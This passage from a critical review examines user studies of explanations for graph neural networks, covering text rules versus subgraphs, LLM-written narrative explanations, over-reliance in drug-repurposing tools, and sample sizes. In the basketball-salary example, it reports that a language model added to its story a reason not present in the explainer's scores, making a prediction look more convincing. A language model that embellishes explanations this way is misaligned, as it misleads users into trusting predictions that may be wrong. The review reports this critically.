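Written explanations might work better than visual ones. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that explains a whole class in words. It finds nodes that are typical of the class according to the GNN's embeddings, then uses a language model to write a rule for each node and revise the rule until it matches the GNN's predictions. For one citation graph, it found that papers in the "Rule Learning" class mention terms such as "inductive logic programming" or mostly have neighbours in the same class.

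The researchers showed 60 people with a background in computing or engineering five pairs of explanations, each with a text and a subgraph for the same class, and asked which they preferred. Text won 200 of the 300 choices. (An appendix gives the total as 275, but 60 people answering five questions would make 300 choices.)

Those choices aren't independent, since one person who dislikes graph drawings can contribute five votes for text. Armgaan and colleagues also made the fairer comparison by counting people, and found that 45 chose text more often and 15 chose subgraphs more often. The closest result on any question was 36 to 24, and the researchers had deliberately picked a small, simple subgraph for that question. People may therefore have been reacting partly to the clutter of the larger drawings.

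Armgaan and colleagues left node features out of the text to make the comparison fair, because a drawing can't show hundreds of them, so the text in the survey contained less than the method would normally provide. But the list of things to consider that participants read before answering favoured text. Its first item was whether the explanation would apply to every node in the class, and a written rule is a general statement, whereas a subgraph usually looks like one example.

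Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, use a language model to turn GNNExplainer's results into a short story about a single prediction. They asked 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to rate three kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. The first was GNNExplainer's subgraph with its feature scores, the second was the story, and the third combined them. Four of the eight ratings were:

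| Quality | Subgraph and scores | Story | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Increases trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Gives confidence in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Participants rated the story and drawing together significantly higher than the subgraph and scores on all eight qualities. They rated the story alone significantly higher on four, including how understandable and convincing it was, but not on trust or confidence. Adding the drawing to the story made a significant difference only to how suitable they thought the explanation was for communicating with others. All but one participant called the stories a useful addition.

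None of these ratings depends on whether the prediction was right. An explanation that increases trust in a wrong prediction is harmful, but it would score as high as one that increases trust in a correct prediction.

One of the published stories shows how this could happen. A GNN predicted that a basketball player had a high salary, partly from the player's Twitter connections. GNNExplainer gave a large weight to a connection with a player on a low salary. The story includes this connection among the evidence that "further supported the prediction", saying that it suggests a strong social relation, and mentions the low salary only in passing. It also suggests that the player's average height might help them adapt to different positions. The language model made the explanation more convincing by adding this reason, which is not in GNNExplainer's scores. Cedro and Martens acknowledge that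 language models can invent things when they interpret graphs, and call for quantitative checks of the stories.

Neither survey asked people to use the explanations for a task, and doing so might have changed their answers. In the DrugExplorer study, three of the 12 participants changed their opinion of the formats after judging the 16 pairs, including the one who had preferred subgraphs during the tutorial. People might also change their minds about text once they had to use it to find a mistake.

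### When an explanation is too convincing

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong prediction because the model made it or because the explanation makes it look right. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies of AI explanations that found blind trust or manipulation of users' trust. They say they did not observe blind trust among their own participants, and suggest the critical nature of medicine may be the reason.

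Their interviews partly support this. All the participants said they first used their own knowledge, and nine said they then checked their decision against the explanation. But when they didn't know the drug or the disease, they judged whether the explanation made sense medically. Five considered a direct path from drug to protein to disease strong evidence. As the Alzheimer's example showed, they can't tell from such a path whether the drug would help or harm.

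Experts can't rely on what they already know when they judge new uses for drugs, so they have to depend on how plausible the explanation seems. GraphMask can produce a plausible path for a wrong prediction as easily as for a right one. Interviews are also a poor way to detect over-reliance, because people who trust an explanation too much don't usually realize it. The results on the four wrong pairs would be much better evidence.

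Participants sometimes added their own reasoning to the explanations. When they saw only lists of important neighbours, two people searched for nodes that appeared on both the drug's list and the disease's list. Others used their medical knowledge to imagine how the drug and disease might be connected. Wang and colleagues think people reshape an unfamiliar explanation until it resembles their own way of reasoning. Experts could then attribute to the model a mechanism they had supplied themselves.

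One pain specialist planned to use DrugExplorer to look for drugs with medically meaningful explanations, then verify the mechanism and check for adverse effects. The physician would then prescribe a promising drug to some patients who weren't responding to standard treatment, and run a clinical trial if it seemed to work. These checks are sensible, but if an explanation makes a poor candidate look good, patients could receive the drug before any trial has tested it for their disease.

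People can also reject an accurate explanation because it seems implausible. Armgaan and colleagues applied their method to a GNN that predicts which users of a question-and-answer site will stay active. Inactive users on this site mostly have links to active ones, so the rule for the inactive class, that a user's neighbours are also inactive, looked like a mistake. When the researchers examined the neighbourhoods, they found that the GNN was wrongly predicting many of the neighbours to be inactive. The rule had described the GNN's behaviour correctly, and a user who dismissed it because it contradicted the data would have missed the GNN's error.

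Evidence of faithfulness in the display could help experts avoid both errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how people respond to such evidence in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*. They showed ten people the neighbourhoods of papers from Cora, smaller subgraphs that served as explanations, and versions of those subgraphs with some parts removed. A chart beside each graph showed the GNN's class probabilities for it, so participants could see how closely each subgraph reproduced the original prediction and how much the removed parts mattered.

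People were much more willing to accept an explanation if the subgraph gave nearly the same probabilities as the full graph. Among those explanations, acceptance was highest when removing a part changed the probabilities a lot. This suggests that people can take faithfulness into account when they see the relevant numbers, which most of the tools don't display. The study was small, though, with 100 ratings from ten people. It also measured only whether people accepted the explanations, which doesn't show whether they could tell if the predictions were right, since a subgraph can faithfully reproduce a wrong prediction.

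### What a dozen experts can show

Huang and colleagues defend their small sample of 12 by saying that they preferred an in-depth study with qualified experts to a larger one with less expert participants, and that this size is typical for such specialized tools. This is reasonable, because few people can judge whether a drug might treat a rare disease, and students might reason about it quite differently from physicians.

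Small samples are also good at revealing problems. If 30% of users would have trouble with some part of a display, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three testers will, and a 99% chance that at least one of 12 will. When all three molIEreVIS users miss the same thing, the designers can be fairly sure that the display needs changing.

They are much worse at measuring how often people make the right decision. In the DrugExplorer experiment, each format had an average of only 12 decisions about wrong pairs. If people rejected six of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Those decisions also concerned the same four pairs, so one prediction that any physician would recognize as wrong could noticeably change the result, even with more participants.

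The researchers could have learned more from the same 12 people. Each participant took about 17 minutes on average to judge 16 pairs. In that time, each could have judged about 26 pairs if the experiment had compared only two formats, paths and no explanation. If half of the predictions had been wrong, the researchers would have had nearly 80 decisions about wrong predictions for each format instead of 12. A participant who accepted every prediction would then have scored 50%, so accepting more predictions could not by itself have looked like better judgement.

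A third format could test directly for over-reliance. It would show some predictions with a medically plausible path that the model hardly used, chosen by a program without access to the model's scores. If people accepted wrong predictions as often with these paths as with GraphMask's, they would be responding to how plausible the paths were, not to what they revealed about the model.
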